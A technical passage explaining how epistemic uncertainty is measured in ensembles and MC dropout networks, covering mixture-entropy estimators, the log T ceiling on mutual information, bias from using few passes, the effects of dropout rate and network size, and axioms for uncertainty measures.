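Computing mutual information for a regression ensemble requires the entropy of the whole predictive distribution, a mixture of T Gaussians. For a single Gaussian, the logarithm cancels the exponential in the density and leaves a quadratic that is easy to average, but the logarithm of a sum of exponentials doesn't simplify this way. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, note that the entropy of a mixture usually has no closed form. Classifiers don't have this difficulty because their mixture is a list of C averaged probabilities.

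With one output, we can approximate predictive entropy by summing −p log p times the grid spacing over a fine grid of outcomes. For two passes with means of −3 and +3 and a noise variance of 1 each, the predictive entropy is 2.108 nats. Each pass has an entropy of 1.419 nats, so the mutual information is 0.689 nats. But with three outputs, a grid with 100 points per output needs a million points.

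Sampling scales better. The user picks a pass at random, draws an outcome from it, computes −log of the mixture's density at that outcome, and repeats this many times. The average is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the mixture's entropy. For a Gaussian with d independent outputs, the −log density of a single draw has a standard deviation of √(d/2), so the standard error from 1,000 draws is about 0.02 nats for one output and 0.36 for 257. An error of 0.36 is serious for an ensemble of five, whose mutual information can be at most 1.609 nats. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen pass's density to the mixture's density estimates mutual information directly and cancels much of the noise.

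Depeweg and colleagues used networks that take an extra random input, so they produce samples of the outcome without a formula for its density. They estimated entropy from the distance between each sample and its nearest neighbours, since small distances indicate a concentrated distribution. They made one estimate from the samples for all weight settings together and one for each setting separately, then subtracted the average of the separate estimates from the combined one. They preferred nearest-neighbour estimates to histograms, which need more tuning, and to smoothed density estimates, which take longer to compute. They warned that entropy is hard to estimate when there are many outputs.

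Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, avoid sampling by applying bounds from Kolchinsky and Tracey. They compute a distance D between every two passes and combine the distances:

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-D(p_s,\,p_t)}\right)$$

The estimate ranges from 0, when all passes are identical and every distance is 0, to log T, when they are all infinitely far apart and only each pass's comparison with itself counts. The formula gives an upper bound on mutual information if D is the KL divergence, and a lower bound if D is the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which is minus the logarithm of the overlap ∫√(p_s p_t). Both distances have exact formulas for Gaussians. If two passes have the same noise variance σ², the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²) and the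 Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of that.

| Two passes, noise variance 1 | Lower bound | Mutual information | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| at −1 and +1 | 0.219 | 0.337 | 0.566 |
| at −3 and +3 | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.693 |

The bounds are close together when the passes hardly overlap but far apart when they overlap partly. Unlike sampling, they also have a bias that doesn't shrink with more computation. Berry and Meger argue that this matters little for choosing training data, which depends only on how inputs rank, and they found that the bounds preserved the ranking in their experiments.

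In those experiments, the pairwise estimates were 10 to 100 times faster than sampling. However, the computation they need grows with the square of the number of passes, as it does for the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence. Berry and Meger also compared how well a network learned when they used each method to choose its training data. On a simulated robot with 11 outputs, sampling matched the pairwise estimates once it used enough samples. On a simulated humanoid with 257 outputs, the final error was about 3.4 with the pairwise estimates and 10.7 with sampling. But because sampling was so slow, they used it to choose from only 100 candidate inputs at a time, compared with 10,000 for the pairwise method, so this result reflects speed as well as accuracy.

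*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) extends the idea to networks whose individual passes can each have several peaks. It takes a lower bound on the entropy of the full mixture and subtracts an upper bound on the entropy of each pass. The true mutual information is at least as large as the difference, which can be negative. For two identical Gaussian passes with one output, the difference is −0.153 nats, although the true mutual information is zero. For the passes at −3 and +3, it is 0.540 nats. The difference is therefore more useful for ranking inputs than as an absolute amount of uncertainty.

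### Why mutual information has a ceiling

The upper limits on mutual information in the first table have short proofs. In classification, mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, which cannot exceed log C.

The limit of log T holds in both classification and regression. The average over T passes includes each pass with a weight of 1/T, so the averaged probability of any outcome is at least 1/T of the probability that any one pass gives it:

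$$\bar p(y) \ge \frac{p_t(y)}{T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)} \le \log T$$

Mutual information is an average of the logarithm on the right, so it cannot exceed log T either. Identifying one of T equally likely candidates takes log T nats of information, so observing the outcome cannot provide more than log T nats about which candidate is correct.

For an ensemble of five, the ceiling of log T is 1.609 nats. With two classes, log C is smaller, at 0.693 nats, so it sets the limit instead. With 1,000 classes, the score from five passes can reach at most 23% of log C. Doubling the number of passes raises log T by only 0.693 nats.

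In regression, the ceiling stops mutual information from increasing with the distance between passes once their predictive distributions no longer overlap. The next table shows two passes, each with a noise variance of 1, as their means move from ±3 to ±30.

| Measure | Passes at −3 and +3 | Passes at −30 and +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-pass variance | 9 | 900 |
| Predictive variance | 10 | 901 |
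| Mutual information | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Pairwise KL divergence | 9 | 900 |

The exponential of the entropy helps to explain this, because it measures effective width, and two curves that don't overlap cover twice the effective width of one however far apart they are. Whether the entropy's insensitivity to distance is a fault depends on the purpose. One measurement would tell which pass is right in either case, so the two inputs are about equally informative as training examples. But if the outputs are distances to an obstacle, being wrong by 30 metres is much worse than being wrong by 3, and the variance reflects that.

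The pairwise KL divergence has no upper bound. For Gaussian passes with equal noise, it equals the between-pass variance divided by the noise variance, so it has no unit but still grows as the passes' means move farther apart.

Some software may report a "mutual information" above the ceiling. Bülte and colleagues give a formula for Gaussian ensembles that compares each pass with a single Gaussian that has the passes' average mean and average noise variance. For the passes in the table, this gives 4.5 at ±3 and 450 at ±30. The result is a usable measure of disagreement, but not the mutual information of the mixture. Subtracting the entropies after replacing the mixture with one Gaussian of the same total variance gives 1.151 and 3.402 instead. These values are too high because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

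Mutual information can also detect disagreement that variance misses. Guilhoto and colleagues point out that two passes can agree on the mean and variance but differ in their peaks. For example, if one pass predicts a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 10, and another predicts two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, the between-pass variance is zero but the mutual information is about 0.13 nats.

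### Does the ceiling hide unfamiliar inputs?

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that the ceiling makes ensembles unreliable at recognising unfamiliar inputs. For each outcome y, they take the highest probability that any pass gives it. The averaged probability cannot exceed this maximum, and it is at least 1/T of it. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the predictive distribution gives

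$$E \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; E + \log T, \qquad E = -\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\left[\max_t \log p_t(y)\right]$$

Predictive entropy can therefore exceed E, the part set by the most confident pass for each outcome, by no more than log T. Expected entropy is never below E, so mutual information cannot exceed log T either. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that different degrees of unfamiliarity can produce similar scores once the passes disagree as much as they can. A score computed from the passes can measure disagreement among the available hypotheses, but not ignorance about missing ones. Aldomà and colleagues recommend modelling separately how plausible the input is.

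The inequality is correct, but it limits only the gap between predictive entropy and E. Predictive entropy can still reach log C, even in a single pass that gives all classes equal probability. In classification, saturation also requires extreme disagreement. An ensemble of five reaches 1.609 nats only if no two members give any probability to the same class. In Aldomà and colleagues' test, which mixed photographs of animals and vehicles with house numbers, mutual information was not systematically higher for the unfamiliar images. The ceiling could explain this only if many of the scores were close to it. A simpler explanation is that the passes agreed on a wrong answer, which Aldomà and colleagues list as a separate type of failure. Saturation is a stronger objection in regression, where two passes come close to the ceiling as soon as they are a few standard deviations apart.

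### Putting scores on a common scale

Entropy is often divided by log C, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. This doesn't change how scores rank within one task, because they are all divided by the same number, but it can mislead when scores are compared between tasks. For example, three classifiers with different numbers of classes might each give their top class a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. If these probabilities are accurate, all three have a 10% chance of error, yet their normalized scores differ.

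| Number of classes | Entropy in nats | Entropy divided by log C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.016 | 0.15 |

Raw entropy rises with the number of classes and normalised entropy falls, so neither is a substitute for the chance of error. Dividing mutual information by log C adds another problem, because the result cannot exceed about 0.23 with five passes on 1,000 classes.

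In regression, the simplest step is to take the square root of the predictive variance. Depeweg and colleagues suggest this because variances have squared units. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres (20 centimetres) is easier to understand than a variance of 0.04 square metres. However, the standard deviations due to noise and disagreement don't sum to the total standard deviation, so any split into these two parts has to use the variances.

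Standard deviations still can't be compared across targets in different units, such as a price and a temperature. Many engineers therefore *standardise* the target before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s in the training data. A predictive variance of 1 then means the prediction is about as uncertain as a guess based only on the overall spread of the training data. To return to the original unit, the user multiplies the variance by s² and adds log s to the differential entropy.

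Dividing an uncertainty by s, the standard deviation of the training targets, gives a result that depends on which examples the training data contains. If depths have a standard deviation of 1 metre in a set of indoor photographs and 20 metres in a set of street scenes, an uncertainty of 0.2 metres becomes 0.2 for the first set and 0.01 for the second. For a robot that needs 10 centimetres of clearance, an uncertainty of 0.2 metres is the same problem in both settings. A few extreme training examples can also inflate s and make every prediction look more certain.

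Gal warns that the uncertainty from MC dropout can have a different scale on different datasets and can grow with the magnitude of the data. Besides rescaling, Gal recommends using percentiles, by counting how many validation examples have a higher uncertainty than the new input. For example, an input with a standard deviation of 5 is among the most uncertain if the network gives nearly all validation examples standard deviations between 0.2 and 2. With another network that gives most validation examples standard deviations between 10 and 15, an input with a standard deviation of 5 is among the most certain.

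Percentiles work for any score, including negative entropies, and don't depend on the unit or the base of the logarithm. They also make it easy to set a threshold. A team that can check 5% of cases by hand can flag every input that scores above the 95th percentile of the validation data. This works as long as the team computes the validation scores and the new scores the same way and the new inputs resemble the validation data.

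But a percentile only compares an input with other inputs. In Gal's example, a standard deviation of 5 metres may be far too large for safe driving even if it is the lowest the network gives. The rule also flags about 5% of familiar inputs however good the network is. Percentiles have a ceiling too. If the highest standard deviation in the validation data is 2, inputs with standard deviations of 5 and 500 both get the top percentile. It is therefore sensible to keep the original score alongside the percentile.

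### Networks that output a class and a number

Some networks predict both a class and a number. For example, a vehicle's camera system may predict what an object is and how far away it is. The entropy of the class and the variance of the distance have different units, so adding them does not give a meaningful overall score. The table shows the result of adding them for two objects.

| | Object A | Object B |
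|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class, in nats | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the distance, in square metres | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Sum, with distance in metres | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sum, with distance in centimetres | 400.6 | 2,500.1 |

Switching the distance from metres to centimetres makes object B appear more uncertain than object A, although the predictions haven't changed. Standardising the distance would remove the dependence on units, but the relative weight of class and distance uncertainty would then depend on the spread of distances in the training data.

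Adding the differential entropy of the distance instead gives a more stable result. If the distance has a Gaussian distribution, the sums are 0.41 for A and 0.83 for B in metres. In centimetres both rise by 4.605, so B's is still higher. But the sum equals the entropy of the joint prediction only if the class and the distance are independent. They are dependent if one pass predicts a car at 10 metres and another predicts a cyclist at 40. When both passes are confident, the mutual information is about 0.693 nats for the class and 0.693 for the distance. Their sum of 1.386 is twice the maximum for two passes, because it counts the same disagreement twice.

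Setting a separate threshold for each output is safer. If a decision requires a single number, the user can combine both uncertainties into an expected loss, which is the chance of a wrong class times the loss from that mistake, plus the predictive variance times the loss per square metre of squared error. Both terms then have the same units, and the user has to state how much a wrong class matters compared with a wrong distance.

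## How the number and source of passes change the scores

A score computed from T passes is an estimate. MC dropout can produce a practically unlimited number of different passes for one input, and the user samples only a few. Ten passes and a hundred passes from the same network therefore give different scores. Part of the difference is systematic, because most of the scores are too low on average when T is small. The scores also depend on the dropout rate, how an ensemble's members were trained and the size of the networks.

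### Why few passes give low scores

Let p̄_∞ be the average prediction over unlimited passes. The average over T random passes, p̄, is sometimes too high for a class and sometimes too low, but it is right on average. These errors do not cancel in the entropy, because entropy is a concave function. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average value of a concave function is never above its value at the average input:

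$$\mathbb{E}[H(\bar p)] \le H(\bar p_\infty)$$

Predictive entropy estimated from few passes is too low on average. Expected entropy does not have this bias because it is a plain average of the entropies of single passes. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so on average it is too low by the same amount as predictive entropy.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the exact shortfall, which is the average KL divergence from p̄ to p̄_∞. With two classes, let m be the true average probability of the first class. For small deviations, the KL divergence is about (p̄ − m)²/(2m(1 − m)). The average of T independent passes has a variance of Var(p)/T, so

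$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2m(1-m)} \approx \frac{\text{mutual information}}{T}$$

The last step uses the variance approximation of mutual information. So, on average, the estimate is about (T − 1)/T of the true mutual information.

A variance computed by dividing by T is, on average, exactly 1 − 1/T times the true variance V. The squared distances of the passes from the true mean average V, but measuring from the passes' own mean μ̄ lowers the result by the squared error of μ̄, which averages V/T. Gal's thesis calls its variance estimator unbiased, although it divides by T. With ten passes, the between-pass part of that estimator is 10% too low on average. The average noise variance does not have this bias.

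Suppose each pass gives the first class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Two passes agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, giving 0.368. The expected estimate is 0.184, half the true value. The between-pass variance likewise averages 0.08 instead of 0.16.

| Passes | Average predictive entropy | Average expected entropy | Average mutual information | Share of the true mutual information | (T − 1)/T |
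|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.325 | 0.184 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.299 | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.325 | 0.335 | 91% | 90% |
| unlimited | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 100% | 100% |

### Correcting the shortfall

Dividing by T − 1 instead of T removes the bias from the between-pass variance. The matching correction for mutual information is to multiply it by T/(T − 1). *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies this correction to pairs of models, where T = 2, so the measured disagreement doubles.

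This factor is only approximate for mutual information, and it fails when disagreement is rare but extreme. Suppose 99% of passes give the first class a probability of 1 and the remaining 1% give it 0. The true mutual information is 0.056 nats. In a sample of ten passes, all ten agree about 90% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. The average estimate is 0.032 nats, or 57% of the true value, and multiplying by 10/9 raises it only to 0.035.

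Christensen and colleagues use a *jackknife* correction instead, which estimates the bias by leaving out one pass at a time:

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = T\,H(\bar p) - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(\bar p_{-i})$$

Here p̄₋ᵢ is the average without pass i. If the bias is proportional to 1/T, it cancels between the two terms. Subtracting expected entropy gives the corrected mutual information without running the network again. In the example with rare disagreement, the jackknife raises the average estimate to 0.041, which is still too low.

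The jackknife can also give impossible values for a single input. For two passes that give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the corrected predictive entropy is 1.061 nats, although the maximum for two classes is 0.693. If each pass is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.1, the corrected mutual information is 0.736 when the passes differ and zero when they agree, which averages to the correct value of 0.368. The correction therefore works better for averages over many inputs than for decisions about one.

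The bias measured in real networks is somewhat larger than the simple factor predicts. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made ten predictions per image and recomputed the scores for every possible set of five. The factor predicts that mutual information from five passes should be 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the value from ten.

| Source of the passes | Expected entropy, 5 and 10 passes | Mutual information, 5 and 10 passes | Ratio of the mutual informations |
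|---|---|---|---|
| ensemble, photographs at lowest resolution | 0.701, 0.704 | 0.034, 0.039 | 88% |
| ensemble, photographs at full resolution | 0.048, 0.048 | 0.059, 0.071 | 83% |
| Laplace approximation, digits, 1% of the training data | 0.009, 0.009 | 0.583, 0.766 | 76% |

As predicted, expected entropy hardly changed. The shortfall was largest in the last row, where each pass gave a nearly certain prediction but the predictions conflicted. The approximation is least accurate for such passes.

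### How many passes are enough

The number of passes needed depends on whether the user wants a score for one input or an average over many. If the predicted means are normally distributed across passes, the variance estimated from T passes for one input has a relative standard error of √(2/(T − 1)). That is 47% for ten passes, 26% for 30 and 14% for 100. Averaging over thousands of test inputs removes most of this random error, but not the bias.

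This helps to explain why researchers often find ten passes sufficient. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) got the same results from 10 and 30 dropout passes, but they reported averages over whole test sets. The bias should make these averages differ by only about 7%, which is easy to miss on their colour-coded maps. Wimmer and colleagues likewise found fairly stable average scores on tabular data for ensembles of 2 to 50 members. Christensen and colleagues tested how well scores for individual images identified unfamiliar ones, and found that adding members improved the results.

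Ten dropout passes are therefore reasonable for comparing datasets, but a decision about a single input needs more, perhaps 100. Adding members to an ensemble of five takes a lot of computation, so its users have to accept noisier scores. If a team chooses a threshold for mutual information with 100 passes and later runs five to save time, its scores will be about 19% lower and it will flag too few inputs. With either method, the number of passes should stay the same after a threshold is set, which mostly avoids this problem without any correction.

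### How dropout settings control the spread

More passes give a better estimate of the spread that a method produces, but that spread may itself be too large or too small. With MC dropout, it depends heavily on the dropout rate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, show this with a very simple network. It has K weights, drops each with probability p and outputs the sum of the rest. If all weights equal w, the output has a mean of wK(1 − p) and a variance of w²Kp(1 − p). Training with squared error on targets with average ȳ leads to w = ȳ/(K(1 − p) + p), so the between-pass variance is

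$$\frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\left(K(1-p)+p\right)^2} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\bar y^2}{K}$$

For 500 weights and an average target of 10, the predicted variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Trained networks had variances of 0.058 and 0.214. When the standard deviation of the target noise rose from 1 to 10, the variances rose only to 0.076 and 0.249.

The variance also grows with the square of the target. If this network predicted a temperature of 10 °C, switching the target to kelvins (283 K) would multiply the variance by about 800, even though a kelvin and a degree Celsius are the same size. Verdoja and Kyrki also saw the spread grow with the output in larger, non-linear networks when they applied dropout just before the last layer. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if the outputs vary widely, because non-linear layers after the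 last dropout can reduce the effect.

Dropout on the first layer can cause a different problem. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, describes a network whose input is a single number. At a first-layer rate of 0.5, half of the masks remove the input, so half of the sampled functions ignore it. Gal therefore sets the rate for that layer to zero.

The dropout rate matters less in some networks. Gal trained deep networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide with rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but by the end both rates gave almost the same uncertainty, presumably because the weights had adapted.

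Tuning the dropout rate cannot fix every problem with the spread across passes. Foong and colleagues (2019) prove that, in some simple cases, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and MC dropout cannot fit two separate clusters of data confidently and also be more uncertain between them.

### Does dropout uncertainty shrink as data grows?

Verdoja and Kyrki's formula does not include the number of training examples, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates. When someone estimates an average from n noisy measurements, for example, the variance of the estimate falls roughly as 1/n. In the simple dropout network at a fixed rate, the variance is the same after a hundred examples as after a million. Ian Osband had made this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Verdoja and Kyrki correct the paper's calculation of the best weights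 but reach the same conclusion.

Osband and colleagues later gave a more general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Suppose an engineer copies every training example a thousand times. The average loss per example stays the same for any set of weights, so if the penalty on the weights is also unchanged, training has the same best solution. The masks also have the same distribution, so the predictions vary across passes exactly as before. A Bayesian who treated the copies as independent observations would become much more certain. The authors concede that the example is somewhat contrived.

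One reply is to tune the dropout rate. *Deep Insights*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, analyses this for linear regression. The objective for choosing the rate contains a term from the prior that favours dropout and a term for the extra error that dropout causes. The error term grows with the number of examples but the prior term does not, so as data accumulates the best rate tends to zero, where all passes give the same output.

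Tuning the dropout rate usually means training a separate network for each candidate rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) avoid this by replacing the on-off masks with continuous ones during training. The loss then varies smoothly with the rate, so gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights. They note that searching over rates takes too much computation for large models and is impossible in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error.

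In his other reply, Gal distinguishes the variance of the weights from the variance of the predictions. At a fixed dropout rate p, a weight of size w is either w or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p)w², which is zero only if w is zero. But a prediction combines many weights, and training can set them so that the prediction hardly changes when some drop out. In an extreme case from their own experiments, Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on a noisy constant and gave its last layer a *bias*, a number added to the layer's output that dropout does not affect. Training set the bias to the constant and the weights to zero, so the predictions no longer varied between passes.

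Fellaji and Pennerath kept the dropout rate at 0.5 when classifying handwritten digits, and the average mutual information of a given network still fell as the training set grew. Osband's argument shows that the spread need not shrink with more data when the dropout rate is fixed, but in practice it sometimes does.

Tuning the dropout rate doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the best rate depends on the assumed noise. Gal trained networks on a noisy curve and compared dropout rates by the likelihood of held-out data. When the assumed noise variance was a fifth of the true value, networks without dropout predicted too little spread to cover the data, and raising the rate helped up to a point. With the correct noise variance, a rate of 0.5 did worse than no dropout. In the first case, the variance between passes made up for noise missing from the model, so it would be wrong to call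 that variance epistemic. In the second case, the theoretical objective was still better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, which may explain why some attempts to learn the rate have failed.

### What disagreement between random starts represents

Deep ensembles have no dropout rate to set. The disagreement among their members measures how much the outcome of training depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so it does not reflect errors that all members share.

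Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write the average member's excess loss over the lowest that any model could achieve as a sum of two parts. Combining the members' predictions removes the first part, which appears as disagreement between them. The second part remains in the combined prediction, and disagreement doesn't measure it. For instance, if every member is too small to represent some pattern in the data, training more of them from new random starts won't reveal the error.

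Young goes further and argues that disagreement between ensemble members reflects the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. In a linear model, the training data may leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Training never moves the weights in those directions, so they keep their random initial values. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.1 but a reasonable prior has a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's variance in those directions is 100 times too small. An initial standard deviation of 10 would make it 100 times too large. When the training objective has a single best predictor, all the members approach it as training continues, so their disagreement tends to zero even if the data leaves real uncertainty.

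Young accepts that practical ensembles fall between these extremes. The argument shows that the size of the disagreement has no guaranteed relation to epistemic uncertainty, but disagreement could still rank inputs usefully.

Ensembles whose members share part of their training show even less disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models along a common path, then split them into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted formula, splitting halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement found between fully separate models, and splitting with a tenth of training left removes about 82%. When the copies trained only small add-on matrices, a low-compute method called LoRA, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. Adding a training term that rewarded disagreement increased it, but mostly by making the individual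 models worse.

### Why larger networks disagree less

Several experiments have found that larger networks show less uncertainty far from the data, although Gal expected them to show more because they can fit the same examples in more ways. On handwritten digits, Fellaji and Pennerath found that mutual information fell as networks grew, both for ensembles of ten and for MC dropout. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was low for large networks with little training data, where they had expected a peak. They call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In the hole, unfamiliar images scored lower than familiar ones more often than not, so the score was worse than guessing at telling them apart. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, and they could not explain why.

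Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible cause. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of M networks, averaging divides the variance between members by M. Their disagreement therefore tends to zero as M grows, even if the individual networks differ as much as ever. The finite-pass shortfall is the same quantity, because the mutual information missing from M passes is the disagreement there would be between separate groups of M passes.

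Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on unfamiliar images fell sharply, and detection of those images slowly got worse. Part of the drop is finite-pass bias, because the measured disagreement is only about half the true value with two groups, compared with 96% with 24.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network acts as an ensemble internally, because each layer sums over many units. The next table shows results for ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The gap is the average mutual information for clothing minus the average for digits, and the last column is the probability that a picture of clothing scores higher than a digit.

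| Width of the networks | Gap in mutual information | Clothing scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| × 4 | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| × 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| × 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The gap nearly halved, but the ranking improved slightly. A threshold chosen for a small network would therefore miss many unfamiliar images if applied to a large one, but a new threshold chosen for the large network would work at least as well as the original did on the small one.

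To test the hypothesis, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten smaller networks inside it that each classified digits well but used different weights. The smaller networks' mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. But the search rewarded differences between the smaller networks, so some disagreement was to be expected. Kirsch accepts that the result does not prove the hypothesis.

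Christensen and colleagues found that using few passes also contributes to low mutual information. They compared image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights. Expected entropy and mutual information were both lower in larger networks, and in the largest, mutual information made up only about 20% of predictive entropy. Larger networks are more confident, and the members of a small ensemble can disagree only slightly when their average prediction is confident. Suppose four of five members give the first class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The predictive entropy is then 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is expected entropy and 0.033 is mutual information.

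For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that mutual information at a given low predictive entropy is largest when at most one member is uncertain. By their formula, expected entropy always exceeds mutual information when predictive entropy is below about 0.26 nats for five members, or about 0.10 nats for ten. A low share of mutual information on confident predictions therefore partly results from having few passes.

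The effect does not always occur, and it can occur without a large network. Wimmer and colleagues found little change in mutual information when they enlarged small networks on tabular data. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that standard graph networks, which smooth information between connected points, converged to very similar predictions when trained from independent starting points. On new kinds of input, where errors grew, an ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

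Larger networks also make smaller errors, so less disagreement is not necessarily a fault. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both disagreement and error in several families of public language models. By their fits, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by 24% to 37% and the part of the error that ensembles cannot reveal by 42% to 53%. Ensembles would then reveal a larger share of the error as models grow, although the error itself shrinks. The size of that share depends on the lowest loss any model could achieve, which nobody knows exactly. For some plausible values of that loss, the share hardly grows.

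## Which properties the measures have and which they lack

More passes give a better estimate of a score, but they don't show whether the score is a good measure of uncertainty. To study that, researchers leave out the network, assume they already have the full second-order distribution, and check how each measure behaves on it.

### Beliefs about a probability

With two classes, such as heads and tails, a prediction is a single number p, the probability of heads. A second-order distribution is a distribution over p. Researchers often call it a *belief* because it describes what someone thinks p might be. Someone who knows that a coin is fair puts all the weight on p = 0.5, while someone who knows less spreads it over many values. With three classes, the belief is a distribution over a triangle. Each corner gives one class probability 1, and the centre gives each class one third.

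A set of passes is a crude belief that puts equal weight on each pass. Bayesian inference produces a smooth belief by updating a prior. For example, someone who starts with every probability p of heads equally likely and then sees one head will weight each p in proportion to its value. Some networks output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass.

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties, or axioms, that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have. The table gives each one a short name for reference.

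| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| non-negativity | No measure is ever negative. |
| certainty | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief puts all its weight on one prediction. |
| ignorance | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief, which weights all predictions equally. |
| spread | Spreading the belief more widely around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty. |
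| centre | Moving the whole belief towards the centre, without changing its shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty. |
| shift | Moving the whole belief in any direction, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same. |

The spread and centre requirements also have weak versions, in which the uncertainty only has to avoid falling.

### The counterexamples

Wimmer and colleagues test the entropy-based split on beliefs about a coin. The next table gives the values in bits, along with the variance of p.

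| Belief about p | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.083 |
| half on "always heads", half on "always tails" | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The uniform belief from 0 to 1 is the usual way to represent complete ignorance about a coin. Wimmer and colleagues would expect nearly all the uncertainty to be epistemic, but the split assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic. The person in the second row knows more, because they have ruled out every coin that can land both ways, but the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. This violates the ignorance requirement.

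Predictive entropy is the same for these two beliefs because it depends only on the average of p, which is one half in both. This violates the strict spread requirement for total uncertainty. For the same reason, total uncertainty is lower in the last row than in the second, although the person in the last row arguably knows less.

The last two beliefs are equally wide, so under the shift requirement they should have the same epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. The 0.08 appears to be an error, because integrating the entropy gives 0.043. Mutual information still violates the requirement, but by much less than in the printed figures. They add that if location does matter, the belief centred on one half should be the more uncertain one. Predictive entropy and expected entropy are higher for that belief, but mutual information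 is lower.

Mutual information also meets the spread requirement, although Wimmer and colleagues write that it can break it. Spreading a belief around the same average leaves predictive entropy unchanged but lowers expected entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. The example in the original paper goes from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This isn't a spread of the required kind, because the average changes from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information still rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, later noted that one of the paper's claims about entropy was incorrect, and it must be this one.

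### Ignorance and conflict

The ignorance requirement and the strict spread requirement contradict each other. Starting from the uniform belief, we can replace each possible coin with one of the two extreme coins. For example, a coin with p = 0.7 becomes "always heads" with probability 0.7 and "always tails" with probability 0.3. Each coin's average stays the same, so this is a spread in the required sense. The result is the even split between "always heads" and "always tails". Under the strict spread requirement, the even split must have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, which the ignorance requirement rules out.

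No measure can therefore satisfy the whole list in its strict form, and failing the ignorance test is not a fault specific to mutual information. One of the two requirements concerns how far apart the plausible predictions are, and the other concerns how few predictions the person has ruled out.

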